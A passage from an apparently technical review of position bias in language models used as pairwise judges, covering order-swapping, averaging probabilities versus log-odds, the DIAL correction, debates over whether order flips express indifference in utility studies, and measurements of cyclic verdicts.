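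Averaging the probabilities from both orders is also common. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), a study of training on preferences from a language model, ran every pair in both orders and used the average as the training label. Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, also average the two orders before fitting scores to several judges' verdicts.

But averaging the two probabilities doesn't recover the preference. In the example, the average of 0.917 and 0.168 is 0.542, while the preference is 0.599. The bias raises x's chance by 0.318 when x comes first and lowers it by 0.431 when x comes second, because a probability above one half has less room to rise than to fall. Averaging the log-odds does recover the preference, since the bias adds 2 in one order and subtracts 2 in the other. The average of 2.4 and −1.6 is 0.4, which converts back to 0.599.

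Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, prove that this holds generally. Whenever the judge has both a preference and a position bias, averaging the probabilities from the two orders still identifies the answer it prefers, but the average is closer to one half than its actual preference. A reward model trained on these averages would tend to learn smaller gaps between answers than the judge's preferences imply.

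One drawback of averaging log-odds is that it can limit the choice of judges. Qian and colleagues could use only open-weight judges, because closed models don't expose the numbers from which they computed probabilities. Log-odds can instead be estimated by sampling many verdicts, but the estimate is infinite if all the samples agree.

Reading probabilities directly can also mislead. Researchers usually take them from the first token the judge would produce, but some judges would not start with a verdict. In *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) tested five small judges with a prompt that asked for a single character. On 924 pairs, all from Qwen3 models, the judge would have begun with something else in at least one order. When they read a verdict from the first token anyway, it flipped with the order on 89.7% of these pairs, compared with 47.5% when the judge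 wrote out its reply. Nearly all of the flips favoured the first answer. Accuracy changed by less than one percentage point in seven of the ten conditions, so this shortcut mostly inflates the estimate of b.

With more than two options, the extra term also only approximates how a model responds to position. *AnyJev Technical Report* (2026) describes a method that rotates a list until every option has occupied every position, then averages the logarithms of the probabilities. This is exact if the effects of option and position add up. Even with this method, reversing the list changed the answer on 13.8% of items in one test and 18.3% in another. Rotation leaves most options next to the same neighbours, and the options can influence each other. This problem doesn't arise with two answers, because the two rotations cover both possible orders.

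### Assigning the order at random

Zheng and colleagues describe assigning positions at random as the more aggressive approach, which can work at a large scale. It needs only one call per pair.

If the order were chosen at random for many pairs like the example, x would come first half the time and win 54.2% of comparisons. Random order therefore shrinks the margin as much as averaging probabilities does, but with more noise. For 1,000 such pairs, the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points, compared with 0.7 when the judge sees every pair in both orders.

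The balance exists only in the total. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) describes an evaluator that learned to favour the first reply even though it was trained on pairs in random order. In an early test, the preferred reply always came first. When the researchers swapped the replies, accuracy fell to 19.2%. They then split each score into a part that depended on content and a part that depended on order, much like d and b, and found that the order part was on average 1.5 times as large as the content part.

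Judging each pair once without randomizing the order is worse. In one test, Gondara and colleagues had judges compare every pair of candidate answers once, always with the earlier-listed answer first. List order was almost unrelated to quality, so with four candidates, a judge unaffected by position would have picked the answer in each place about 25% of the time. DeepSeek-V4-Flash picked the last answer 44.6% of the time, and Nemotron, an open-weight model from Nvidia, picked the first 67.5% of the time.

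### Fitting a position term beside the scores

If b is the same for every pair, researchers can estimate it once and subtract it everywhere. *LLM Comparative Assessment* (2023) uses an early version of this correction. It multiplies the odds of the first answer by a constant, chosen so that each position wins half the time overall, which is the same as adding a fixed amount to the log-odds. When b is 2, the multiplier is about 0.135, and it turns both of the example's probabilities into 0.599.

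In *Efficient LLM Comparative Assessment*, Liusie, Fathullah and colleagues (2024) point out that a second call for each pair may not be the best use of a budget. They estimate the bias from the average probability the judge gives the first answer, assuming that two randomly chosen answers are equally good on average.

DIAL, the method of Cai and colleagues, estimates the scores and the bias together. For each judge, the log-odds that item i beats item j are

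s(i) − s(j) + a × b

where s(i) and s(j) are the judge's scores for the two items, and a is +1 if i comes first and −1 if it comes second. The fitting procedure looks for the scores and the value of b that make all the verdicts most probable. The items here are chatbots, which meet on many different questions, so the data contain win rates even if each verdict is perfectly repeatable. DIAL then adjusts the corrected scores toward a small number of human judgments, which is a separate step.

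This method doesn't always need both orders. Suppose a judge sees A before B, B before C and A before C, and the log-odds for the first item are 2 each time. Scores alone can't explain this, because gaps of 2 between A and B and between B and C would make a gap of 4 between A and C. Equal scores and a position bias b of 2 fit all three results exactly. Any three items that have all been compared with one another provide this kind of evidence. But if every chatbot is compared only with one reference chatbot, always in the same order, the method can't separate b from the reference's score.

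Cai and colleagues tested DIAL on more than 410,000 judgments that they collected from 21 judges, in both orders. In one test, they used the five judges most sensitive to order and discarded all but 5% of the judgments in one order. Rankings that ignored order then became much worse at predicting human choices, while DIAL's predictions remained stable. DIAL's predictions also remained stable when the researchers added eight artificial judges that picked the first answer 90% of the time.

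The main assumption is that b is constant across pairs. Fitting a single b to all pairs depends on this assumption, but averaging the log-odds from the two orders does not. Any two log-odds have an average, d, and a distance from it, b, so averaging works even if every pair has its own b.

Gondara and colleagues estimated bias on a scale from −2 to +2 by swapping the answers in 500 comparisons per judge, and also had the judges compare 4,000 answers with identical copies. Nemotron's bias toward the first answer was 0.89 in the swapped comparisons and 0.92 with identical answers, as expected if b is constant. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.5-9B leaned toward the second answer by 0.33 in the swapped comparisons but called a tie on at least 95% of the identical pairs, so their bias depended on the pair.

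Position bias that varies between pairs may not distort a ranking much. In a simulation, Cai and colleagues let the bias, b, vary between pairs with a standard deviation of up to 1, but still fitted a single value for each judge. The rank correlation with the correct order fell from about 0.97 to 0.93. Their model also cannot represent ties, so they excluded the 7% to 11% of judgments that were ties. They acknowledge that a judge may declare ties more often in one order than in the other, which would also be position bias.

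### What happens to cycles

The calculations below are illustrations with invented scores and a b of 2, except where the bias varies.

Judging each pair in only one order can create a cycle among equally good answers. Suppose A, B and C are equally good and the judge, run at temperature 0, always picks the first answer. If the prompts put A before B, B before C and C before A, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. With random orders, this happens to one trio in four, the same rate as for a judge that picks at random. Repeating the prompts wouldn't expose the problem, but swapping the answers would, because all three verdicts would flip. If the prompts instead follow the order of a fixed list, the verdicts form a transitive ranking that reflects only the list.

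Recording flips as ties prevents such false cycles but can break transitivity in a milder way. Suppose A, B and C have scores of 3, 1.5 and 0. At temperature 0, the gap of 1.5 between neighbours is smaller than the bias, so the researcher records A ~ B and B ~ C. The gap of 3 between A and C is larger than the bias, so A beats C in both orders. This pattern is called a semiorder. Duncan Luce introduced it in 1956 to describe people who cannot detect small differences, such as one more grain of sugar in a cup of coffee. Here the judge's scores differ for all three answers, and the ties come entirely from the position bias.

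Averaging probabilities causes a subtler problem. Let the scores be 2, 1 and 0:

| Pair | Gap in scores | Probability without position bias | Average over both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 1 | 0.731 | 0.611 |
| B beats C | 1 | 0.731 | 0.611 |
| A beats C | 2 | 0.881 | 0.741 |

A probability of 0.611 corresponds to log-odds of about 0.45. Two such gaps add up to 0.90, so the Bradley–Terry model predicts that A beats C with a probability of 0.711. The actual average over the two orders is 0.741. A researcher who tested the averaged results against the Bradley–Terry model could reject it, even though the judge's preferences follow it exactly.

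Cai and colleagues prove that some mismatch is almost unavoidable when three items have all been compared with each other and the position bias b isn't zero, but they caution that it may be small. For close pairs, averaging shrinks all the gaps by nearly the same factor, about 0.42 when b is 2, and the ranking survives. This kind of averaging also can't create a cycle, because it always leaves the preferred answer's win probability above one half.

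The opposite problem arises when the preferences themselves are cyclic. Suppose the judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each with a d of 1. Averaging log-odds gives 0.731 for each preference and averaging probabilities gives 0.611, so both methods preserve the cycle. But at temperature 0, every verdict flips with the order because the bias is stronger than all three preferences, and the researcher records three ties instead of a cycle. If there are fewer cycles after swapping, the order may have created the missing ones, or ties may be hiding them.

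At temperature 0, position bias in this model can't produce a cycle of three answers in which each beats the next in both orders, even if the bias varies from pair to pair. To win in both orders, an answer needs a score difference d greater than the size of the bias b, so d must be positive. No set of scores can make all three differences around a cycle positive.

Qian and colleagues write that averaging the two orders "enforces commutativity by construction", meaning that the result for a pair no longer depends on which answer came first. They define a separate measure for cycles. Averaging can't make the verdicts transitive, because it makes each pair symmetrical without restricting how the results for three pairs fit together.

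### Biases that move with the text

Swapping the answers removes only bias that depends on position. If a judge favours long answers, it favours them in both positions, so the swap leaves that bias intact. In the first example, the preference of 0.4 for x might consist of a quality difference of −0.5 and a bonus of 0.9 for length. The probabilities would still be 0.917 and 0.168, and averaging the log-odds would still give x a probability of 0.599, even though x is the worse answer.

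Xu and colleagues prove that verdicts alone can identify the position term, but that no number of them can separate an answer's quality from a bonus for a fixed feature such as length. Raising the bonus in their model and lowering the quality score of every long answer by the same amount leaves all the predicted probabilities unchanged. On 48 sets of real verdicts, changing the assumed bonus made no difference to how well the model fitted, even with 26 times as many comparisons.

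In Xu and colleagues' main experiment, each set had 30 answers, of which five were entirely correct, and some answers had extra wording that added no content. Counting wins and taking a majority vote over both orders each recovered 61% of the correct answers, while correcting for length recovered 85%. The length correction worked because the extra wording had been added without regard to correctness. Xu and colleagues knew this because they had built the answers themselves.

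## Whether an order-driven verdict means indifference

Judging a pair in both orders shows whether a verdict depends on position, but not why. When a model picks the same position in both orders, Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a sign that it has no preference between the two options and picks by position because the prompt allows only "A" or "B".

### Preferences over states of the world

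To study what models value, Mazeika and colleagues assembled 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They asked 18 open-source and 5 proprietary models which of two states they would prefer. They presented each pair in both orders and usually repeated each prompt ten times at temperature 1. Since 500 states make 124,750 pairs, they used a procedure that looks for the most informative pairs instead of asking about all of them.

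They fitted their random utility model to the averaged choices. With μ(x) for the average utility of outcome x and σ²(x) for its variance, the chance of choosing x over y is

P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. If the averages differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model chooses x about 84% of the time.

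To test the fit, they used the fitted utilities to predict choices they had held back. Accuracy rose with the size of the language model, and larger models were also more decisive. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled trios formed a cycle, compared with the 25% that random choices would produce. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) applied the procedure to seven newer models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini, and the fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-back choices on average.

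### A car or $3,000

Even the strongest models in the study sometimes chose by position. Mazeika and colleagues looked at a random sample of pairs on which GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had not settled on one outcome. GPT-4o leaned toward "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaned strongly toward "B", and each model tended to lean the same way across all its uncertain pairs.

In an appendix on order effects, they illustrate their explanation with a choice between a sum of money and a car:

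| Sum offered | GPT-4o's reply when the money is A | GPT-4o's reply when the car is A | What it chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | B | A | The car both times |
| $3,000 | A | A | Whatever came first |
| $10,000 | A | B | The money both times |

GPT-4o takes the car when the sum is small and the money when the sum is large, so it isn't ignoring the content. Somewhere in between, where the two should be about equally attractive, it answers "A" whichever option is labelled A. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that the model has learned to express indifference by always picking A. A person might do the same on a survey with no "don't mind" option.

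They also fitted utilities for many models, with and without averaging over the two orders, and the averaged version predicted held-out choices markedly better. They call this strong evidence that order effects indicate neutrality and do not undermine the model's other preferences.

### From correcting an error to recording a preference

Swap-and-average began as a correction for position bias. Wang and colleagues and Zheng and colleagues wanted to know which answer was better, and they could not tell from a verdict that changed with the order. The indifference reading uses the same arithmetic to measure preferences. If GPT-4o answers "A" in both orders, the average gives the car and the $3,000 half the choices each, and the fit treats this as evidence that their utilities are close. A benchmark designer would call this order flip a tie for lack of a better option, but here it counts as a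 measurement of indifference, written $3,000 ~ car.

Interpreting order flips as indifference changed the argument about whether models have preferences at all. Coherent preferences can include indifference, so if flips express it, they don't show that a model's preferences are incoherent. Without this interpretation, a sceptic could cite the flips as proof that the choices depend on trivial features of the prompt. Mazeika and colleagues also measured the low rate of cycles on choices they had already averaged over both orders.

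However, averaging over both orders gives the same 50–50 result for a model that always answers "A", a model that answers at random and a model that can't compare the two options. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) distinguishes indifference from conflict among a person's own values, and notes earlier work suggesting that forced binary replies can obscure such undecided states. Choosing between the pyramids and the giant panda would be an example of conflict, but a forced choice averaged over both orders could record them as equally valuable.

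*When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) has a similar problem with eight questions of taste, such as choosing a name for a café or a melody. One of Anthropic's Opus models scored only 0.03 for how extreme its choices were. According to the study, this could mean either calibrated indifference or that the model had locked onto one position, but the study does not determine which.

### What a better fit can show

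The car example has another explanation. In the additive model of position bias, a judge has a preference d for one option over the other and a bias b toward the first position, both in log-odds. Suppose that GPT-4o's d for the money over the car is −4 at $1,000, 1 at $3,000 and 4 at $10,000, and that b is 2. These values produce every reply in the table at temperature 0. Yet the model is not indifferent at $3,000, because without the bias it would have a 73% chance of taking the money.

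The two explanations differ on what should happen when the sum changes slightly. Someone who is exactly indifferent between $3,000 and a car, and who prefers more money to less, should take $3,100 over the car. A biased chooser would keep answering "A" for every sum that puts d between −2 and 2. A wider range of such sums would mean a larger bias relative to how much the model values money. The published example includes only three sums, too far apart to settle this. A wide range wouldn't refute every version of the indifference reading, because a model could also fail to register small differences, as people do with grains of sugar in coffee, but a utility function doesn't represent that kind of indifference.

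The improvement in fit doesn't favour either explanation. The fitted utilities have no term for position, so a choice decided by position enters the fit as an error or, worse, as evidence of a preference. Averaging removes most of this disturbance whatever its cause, so utilities fitted to averaged choices should predict better even if the judge isn't indifferent about any pair. The test does show that the effect of position isn't part of a stable ranking of outcomes, but the measurement-fault explanation also implies this.

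A more telling comparison would be between two fits that both include position, one in which it counts on every pair and one in which it counts only when the utilities are equal. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) comes close to this. It presented models with choices in both orders and measured how often they picked the same position each time. It also estimated the strength of the preference by averaging the log-odds from the two orders:

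| Type of choice | Same position picked in both orders | Average strength of preference, in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| One option is clearly better | 0% | 6.1 |
| The options involve a trade-off | 14% | 4.2 |
| The options have equal objective utility | 42% | 1.8 |

In the first row, position decided none of 1,260 choices, but the models' log-odds still included a position term, too small to change the outcome. An additive bias would produce this pattern. If a model used position only when indifferent, we would not expect the term to appear when one option was clearly better.

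The last row also fits poorly with the indifference reading. These options were equally good by an objective formula, but the models still chose by content on 58% of pairs. A preference of 1.8 in log-odds corresponds to choosing one option about 86% of the time. This preference is an average over all pairs, including those with no flip, so some of the flips may still reflect real indifference.

### An exchange over $30

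A critic of the study by Mazeika and colleagues reran some of its prompts and discussed the results online with Mazeika. One prompt asked GPT-4o-mini to choose between saving a Muslim person from a terminal illness and receiving $30. The critic measured a 68% chance that the model would take the money when that option came second, and a 99.999% chance that it would save the person when the money came first.

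The critic suggested treating position as something the model might value and estimating its utility along with the other utilities. The critic guessed that, by the study's own method, appearing in the favoured position would be worth many dollars or lives. Mazeika replied that order effects are a way of representing indifference, much as a person with no preference might always pick "A". The critic said that this made a lot of sense and expressed doubt about their own suggestion.

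The critic's own numbers suggest that this concession was too generous. GPT-4o-mini's log-odds of saving the person were about −0.8 when that option came first and 11.5 when it came second. The average is 5.4, which corresponds to a 99.5% preference for saving the person, and the bias toward the second position is 6.1. Because the bias is larger than the preference, the model would choose the second option in both orders at temperature 0. Treating that flip as indifference would imply that the model values a human life at $30, although the same data indicate a strong preference for saving the person.

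These numbers are unreliable. Mazeika tried the prompt and found that the model chose to save the person more than 95% of the time. When the critic tried again, identical prompts sometimes gave roughly 60–40 odds in favour of the money and sometimes 90–10 in favour of the person. The estimated preference for saving the person is strong with either set of odds, but the flip that makes the model look indifferent appears only with the first.

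Asking the model to explain its choice may not show whether it is indifferent. Mazeika mentioned, based on a few examples, that models tend to rationalise a choice afterwards, so a model split 50–50 won't always say it is indifferent.

Most of the exchange concerned the wording of the questions. The original prompts described people being saved but didn't specify what would happen to the others. When the critic spelled out that the people in the other option would die, the number of Christian lives that GPT-4o implicitly traded for one atheist life fell from 5.9 to 1.4. Mazeika answered that the two wordings describe different states of the world, but agreed that the models don't have a single utility function. Mazeika added that letting a model reason before answering also brought the exchange rates much closer to one. So averaging over both orders can produce a neat set of utilities whose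 sizes still depend heavily on how the question is asked.

### Preferences that appear at a higher temperature

*Fragile Preferences* (Yin, Vardi and Choudhary, 2025) tests the indifference reading directly by looking for a hidden preference in pairs on which a model chooses entirely by position. GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B chose the better of two paint colours for a child's room, or the stronger of two job candidates from their résumés. They answered with the name of the colour or candidate, so a bias toward the letter "A" could not affect the results. In Mazeika and colleagues' prompts, "A" always came first, which makes the effects of letter and position hard to separate.

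Yin and colleagues sort pairs by how often the model chooses option a over option b, counting both orders equally:

| Class | Share choosing a at temperature 0 | Share choosing a at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Robust preference for a | About 100% | Above 50% |
| Fragile preference for a | About 50% | Above 50% |
| Indifference | About 50% | Exactly 50% |

At temperature 0, a fragile preference looks the same as indifference, because the model always picks the same position and each option wins half the time across the two orders. Yin and colleagues give an example in which a has a utility of 5, b has a utility of 5.1, and coming first adds 0.2. Without noise, whichever option comes first wins. Suppose the first option's utility also varies at random by up to 0.4 in either direction. Then b wins 87.5% of the time when it comes first and 37.5% when it comes second. Its average across the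 two orders is 62.5%, which shows the preference for b that the position bonus had hidden.

For the colour test, Yin and colleagues divided colours into four levels of quality and used one pair per level for each model, twelve pairs in all. At temperature 0, the models chose the same position at least 98% of the time on every pair. The researchers had deliberately picked pairs in which neither colour won consistently, so this figure doesn't show how common position bias is, but the indifference reading would classify all twelve pairs as cases of indifference.

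They then collected 600 choices per pair at temperature 1. Eight of the twelve pairs showed a statistically significant preference, with the favoured colour receiving 54% to 65% of the choices. Claude 3 Haiku, for example, chose Pale Linen over Oyster 64% of the time, and Llama 3 8B chose Hot Pink over Burgundy 65% of the time.

One or two significant results in twelve tests could be luck, but eight could not. Five of the eight would remain significant after a strict correction for the number of tests. The test also treated all 600 choices as having the same underlying probability, which overstates the random variation when position drives the choices. This makes the test cautious, so it is more likely to have missed preferences than to have found ones that don't exist.

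Yin and colleagues describe the effects as small, which is true of the averages. But when a model has a position bias, averaging its probabilities over both orders makes its preference look weaker. At temperature 1, Claude 3 Haiku chose the second colour about 80% of the time on the Pale Linen and Oyster pair. Together with Pale Linen's 64% share, this implies that the model chose Pale Linen about 34% of the time when it came first and 94% when it came second. The log-odds of these two figures average about 1.0, so without the bias Claude 3 Haiku would choose Pale Linen about 74% of the time. This is a rough estimate, because the two shares come from samples of different sizes, but such a preference is hard to call indifference.

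The results for résumés were weaker. Five of twelve pairs showed a significant preference, and the clearest was a 66–34 split by Llama 3 8B. Claude 3 Haiku showed no preference, with splits no further from even than 49–51, but its position bias could have hidden one. Across a broader set of comparisons at the same temperature, it chose the second résumé 99% of the time in the third quality level and 100% in the lowest. A judge that always picks the second résumé will split its choices evenly whatever it prefers. If d is 1 and the bias is 6, the preferred option gets 50.3% of the choices, a difference that 600 trials would almost certainly miss. An even split at temperature 1 therefore doesn't establish that a model is indifferent, although a significantly uneven one can rule indifference out.

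This problem affects the random utility fit in Mazeika and colleagues' study less than it would affect a test at temperature 0. They also sampled at temperature 1, so a 64–36 split would appear in their data as a mild preference. But ten replies to each prompt are far too few to tell a 56–44 split from an even one. Their procedure may handle many fragile preferences reasonably well even if their explanation of the order effects is wrong.

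### A default that changes with quality

Yin and colleagues also found that the favoured position depended on how good the options were. The table gives the share of choices that went to the first option at temperature 1. The researchers repeated the colour test on Claude 4 Sonnet, a later model.

| Model and task | Highest quality | Second level | Third level | Lowest quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
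| GPT-4o-mini, colours | 98% | 89% | 31% | 21% |
| Claude 3 Haiku, colours | 73% | 15% | 20% | 15% |
| Llama 3 8B, colours | 72% | 86% | 60% | 16% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, colours | 91% | 16% | 4% | 2% |
| GPT-4o-mini, résumés | 100% | 23% | 3% | 0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku, résumés | 63% | 11% | 1% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B, résumés | 82% | 83% | 8% | 0% |

Every row starts with a lean toward the first option and ends with a lean toward the second. Each colour figure comes from a single pair, so some of the variation may be due to the particular colours. The résumé figures cover four professions and show the same shift.

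Something in the options affects which position wins, even when it doesn't determine which option wins. An indifferent chooser following a fixed rule, such as "always pick A", would have no need to respond to quality. Yin and colleagues suggest that the models may compare each option with an implicit reference point from their training data, which would lead them to rate options above it too high and those below it too low. They offer this as one possible explanation, and it doesn't easily explain their finding that some models favoured the middle of three options.

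The verdicts could still express indifference if the model has learned a more elaborate convention, answering "first" for two good options and "second" for two bad ones. That would be a strange convention to learn, but the data don't rule it out. A new version of the car example could test whether GPT-4o uses a simpler convention, a fixed placeholder. In the original, both prizes are desirable and GPT-4o chose the first, as GPT-4o-mini did with the best colours and résumés. If GPT-4o instead had to choose between losing a car and losing $3,000, a fixed placeholder would still produce "A" in both orders, while the quality effect might produce "B".

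### Allowing a neutral reply

If models pick by position because they have no other way to express indifference, they should stop when given one, but the results are mixed.

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) revisited Mazeika and colleagues' finding that GPT-4o seemed to value human lives differently depending on nationality. They asked GPT-4o to compare saving a person from one country with saving a person from another, for every pairing of 11 countries and in both orders. On a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle, it chose "No preference" in 100% of comparisons. When they removed that option, a ranking of countries appeared.

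This seems to support the indifference reading, because the model was neutral whenever it could be, but its forced choices didn't average out to 50–50. Each country appeared first as often as second, and Khan and colleagues averaged the results, so a model that expressed its indifference by always picking one position would have given every country the same score. GPT-4o gave them different scores, so something about the countries themselves must have influenced its forced choices. It may have had faint preferences that were too weak for "Somewhat prefer", or it may have learned that "No preference" is the proper reply to a question about nationality and the value of a life, whatever it chooses otherwise.

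The experiment by Khan and colleagues, which used one model, shows that the apparent ranking depends on the reply options. It doesn't show how the exchange rates would have changed, because it compared one life with one life and averaged the ratings, whereas Mazeika and colleagues varied the number of lives and derived exchange rates from fitted curves.

A neutral reply can also mean more than one thing. *Mind the Gap* (2026) gave models moral dilemmas with two neutral options, "Equal" for actions that are equally valid and "Depends" for cases in which the model can't decide. It left both out of the rankings and reported their frequency separately. Averaging over both orders would instead have recorded the two actions in each of these dilemmas as equal in value.

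Evidence from pairwise judges suggests that an order-driven verdict does not simply mean indifference. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4-Turbo compare answers from three chatbots of similar quality and explain its reasoning before each verdict. They counted the instructions on which each of the three comparisons favoured the same answer in both orders. Allowing ties reduced the count from 301 to 210, or from 268 to 181 when the prompt included a checklist of criteria. They concluded that allowing ties amplifies position bias, and suggested that the judge may call a tie instead of looking for subtle differences.

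Their measure may exaggerate the effect. They define a preference as consistent if it stays above one half in both orders or below one half in both. Taken literally, a judge that called a tie in both orders would not count as consistent, even though it had used the tie option as intended. Some of the 91 lost instructions could be such cases. The effect on transitivity also depends on how intransitive cases are counted. Without the checklist, allowing ties raised the number of intransitive cases from 47 to 92 by one method, but lowered it from 153 to 144 by another that applied a threshold to the judge's preferences.

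Earlier results support the same conclusion without relying on that definition. Zheng and colleagues and Shi and colleagues both found strong position bias in judges that could declare a tie, and Gondara and colleagues found it in Nemotron even when the two answers were identical. For these judges, the lack of a neutral reply can't be the main reason they chose by position.

The two kinds of task may differ. A question about the value of lives in two countries has an obvious neutral answer, which developers have good reason to encourage, whereas a question about which of two essays is better prompts the judge to pick a winner. Khan and colleagues' result may therefore be better evidence of when a model will claim to be neutral than of what its forced choices mean.

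### How much an order flip reveals

In the additive model, a flip at temperature 0 shows that the preference is weaker than the bias. How close that is to indifference depends on the size of the bias:

| Bias b, in log-odds | Strongest preference that a flip can hide |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% to 47.5% |
| 0.5 | 62% to 38% |
| 2 | 88% to 12% |
| 6 | 99.8% to 0.2% |

Treating flips as indifference is nearly right for a judge with a bias of 0.1, and the distinction matters little in practice. When the bias is 6, a flip reveals almost nothing about the judge's preference. Either reading, indifference or measurement fault, can therefore look correct depending on the judge. A judge's bias may also differ between tasks, and Yin and colleagues' results suggest that it can even change direction with the quality of the options, so a single estimate of b for each model won't always be enough to interpret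 its flips.

Mazeika and colleagues' stronger claim, that picking by position is a learned way of expressing neutrality, has less support. In their appendix, they infer this learning from the pattern of choices and do not examine training. The colour tests found preferences behind most of the flips they examined, and position affected the log-odds even when the models had a clear favourite. The claim could still be true of some models on some questions. For example, GPT-4o may be indifferent between the car and the $3,000.

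One way to test whether an order-driven verdict means indifference is to state the indifference in the prompt. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026) uses a prompt that describes what a user prefers and where the user is indifferent, for instance between vivid and muted finishes. Separate tasks ask the model to report what the description states, to make a forced choice for the user, and to choose with an "indifferent" reply available. If the model picks by position to express indifference, it should do so in the forced choice when the user is indifferent, but not when the neutral reply is available or when the user has even a mild preference. An ordinary position bias would also shift the log-odds when the user has a mild preference, and could reverse the choice if it were strong enough.

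## Cyclic verdicts, and how many remain after both orders are judged

An order flip involves one pair of answers, while a cycle involves at least three pairs. Judging both orders exposes every flip, but how many cycles it removes depends on what causes them. Researchers began to measure the transitivity of model judgments in 2024. The fullest study, *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* by Xu and colleagues, appeared in February 2025. It tested two judges from 2023, so its reported rates are for models that are now several generations old.

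### Measurements from 2024

In *Aligning with Human Judgement*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) ranked texts with a merge sort, which saves comparisons by assuming that the verdicts are transitive. They proposed transitivity as a measure of a judge's ability. They inferred it without counting cycles, by running the sort ten times with different random seeds and recording how much the ranking's correlation with human ratings varied. By this measure, GPT-3.5-Turbo was more transitive than Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B.

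*Aligning with Logic* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) measures cycles directly, as the share of five-item sets in which the judge's verdicts contain none. The ten verdicts in a set have 1,024 possible combinations, of which 120 form a ranking, so a judge that chose at random would score about 12%. When ten judges compared the coherence of news summaries, their scores ranged from 82.5% to 96.2%. GPT-3.5-Turbo scored lowest and Mistral 7B scored 95.1%. Their order was reversed in the merge-sort test on the same dataset, so a stable correlation with human ratings is evidently a poor guide to how often a judge's verdicts form cycles.

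These scores look worse than rates per trio would, because a single cyclic trio is enough to give a set of five a cycle. Each set contains ten trios, and a set with a cycle has between one and five cyclic trios. GPT-3.5-Turbo had a cycle in 17.5% of sets, so between 1.75% and 8.75% of its trios were cyclic.

The scores also come from a single order, because the algorithm in Liu and colleagues' *Aligning with Logic* shows the judge each pair once, with the earlier-listed item first. A judge that always picked the first item would score 100%. Mistral 7B chose the same summary in both orders on only 59.9% of pairs, so position bias may have contributed to its high score.

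### Three chatbots and 805 instructions

AlpacaEval ranks chatbots by how often a judge prefers their answers to 805 instructions over those of one baseline, GPT-4-Turbo. The judge never compares most of the chatbots with each other, so the ranking relies on transitivity. Xu and colleagues took the stored answers of 20 chatbots and had GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo compare them directly. They ran the judges at temperature 0, recorded the probability of each choice, asked twice in each order and averaged the four results.

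Each instruction then yields three averaged probabilities for any three chatbots. Xu and colleagues counted a probability above 0.525 as a win, one below 0.475 as a loss and anything between as a tie. They called a case non-transitive if the three results fit no ranking, even one with ties. The table shows the share of non-transitive cases for four trios, with and without the tie band.

| Chatbots compared | GPT-4-Turbo, with ties | GPT-4-Turbo, no tie band | GPT-3.5-Turbo, with ties | GPT-3.5-Turbo, no tie band |
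|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Qwen1.5 72B, Mistral 7B (all far apart) | 3.98% | 0.25% | 21.37% | 1.12% |
| GPT-4o, Qwen1.5 72B, Claude 3 Sonnet (last two close) | 5.96% | 1.24% | 22.48% | 0.25% |
| Yi 34B, Qwen1.5 72B, Mistral 7B (first two close) | 3.98% | 0.99% | 22.86% | 1.86% |
| Qwen1.5 72B, Claude 3 Sonnet, GPT-4 (all close) | 8.45% | 2.86% | 20.87% | 1.99% |

Xu and colleagues emphasise the figures with ties. GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts were non-transitive in 4.0% to 8.5% of cases, most often when all three chatbots were close in quality. GPT-3.5-Turbo's were non-transitive in about 21% to 23% of cases, whichever chatbots it compared.

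Most of these cases include a tie and are not cycles. Three comparisons with three possible results each can come out in 27 ways, of which 13 fit a ranking. Of the 14 that don't, two are cycles and the other 12 include at least one tie, such as A ~ B and B ~ C with A ahead of C, the pattern that arises when a judge misses small differences. Without the tie band, exact ties almost never occur, so nearly every remaining case is a cycle. GPT-4-Turbo's share then drops to 0.25% to 2.86%, or 2 to 23 of the 805 instructions. Mazeika and colleagues found a rate of the same order, under 1%, for the largest models they tested.

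The gap between the two judges also disappears. GPT-3.5-Turbo had such a strong position bias that its averaged probabilities clustered around one half, and the tie band turned many of them into ties. If the small departures from one half had been random, a quarter of the trios would have formed cycles, but at most 2% did. The departures must therefore follow a fairly consistent ranking. Xu and colleagues suspect that this ranking reflects other fixed biases, such as a bias toward long answers, and introduced the tie band partly to keep such biases out of the count.

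### A graded measure

A count of cases treats a near miss and a flat contradiction alike, so Xu and colleagues also measured the degree of non-transitivity. In the Bradley–Terry model, two comparisons predict the third. If s(A,B) is the log-odds that A beats B, then

s(A,B) = s(A,C) − s(B,C)

If A beats C with a probability of 80% and B beats C with a probability of 60%, the model predicts that A beats B with a probability of about 73%. A judge that gives A a 95% probability of beating B produces no cycle but departs from the model. Xu and colleagues compare the judge's probabilities with the model's for all three pairs, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions agree and grows as they move apart. The average of the three divergences ranged from 0.112 to 0.143 for GPT-4-Turbo and from 0.259 to 0.265 for GPT-3.5-Turbo.

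Xu and colleagues read the higher values as substantial non-transitivity in GPT-3.5-Turbo, but position bias alone can raise this graded measure by making verdicts depart from the Bradley–Terry model. Averaging probabilities over both orders doesn't fully correct this, so the measure can't show that the weaker judge had less transitive preferences.

### Position bias and the cycles it doesn't explain

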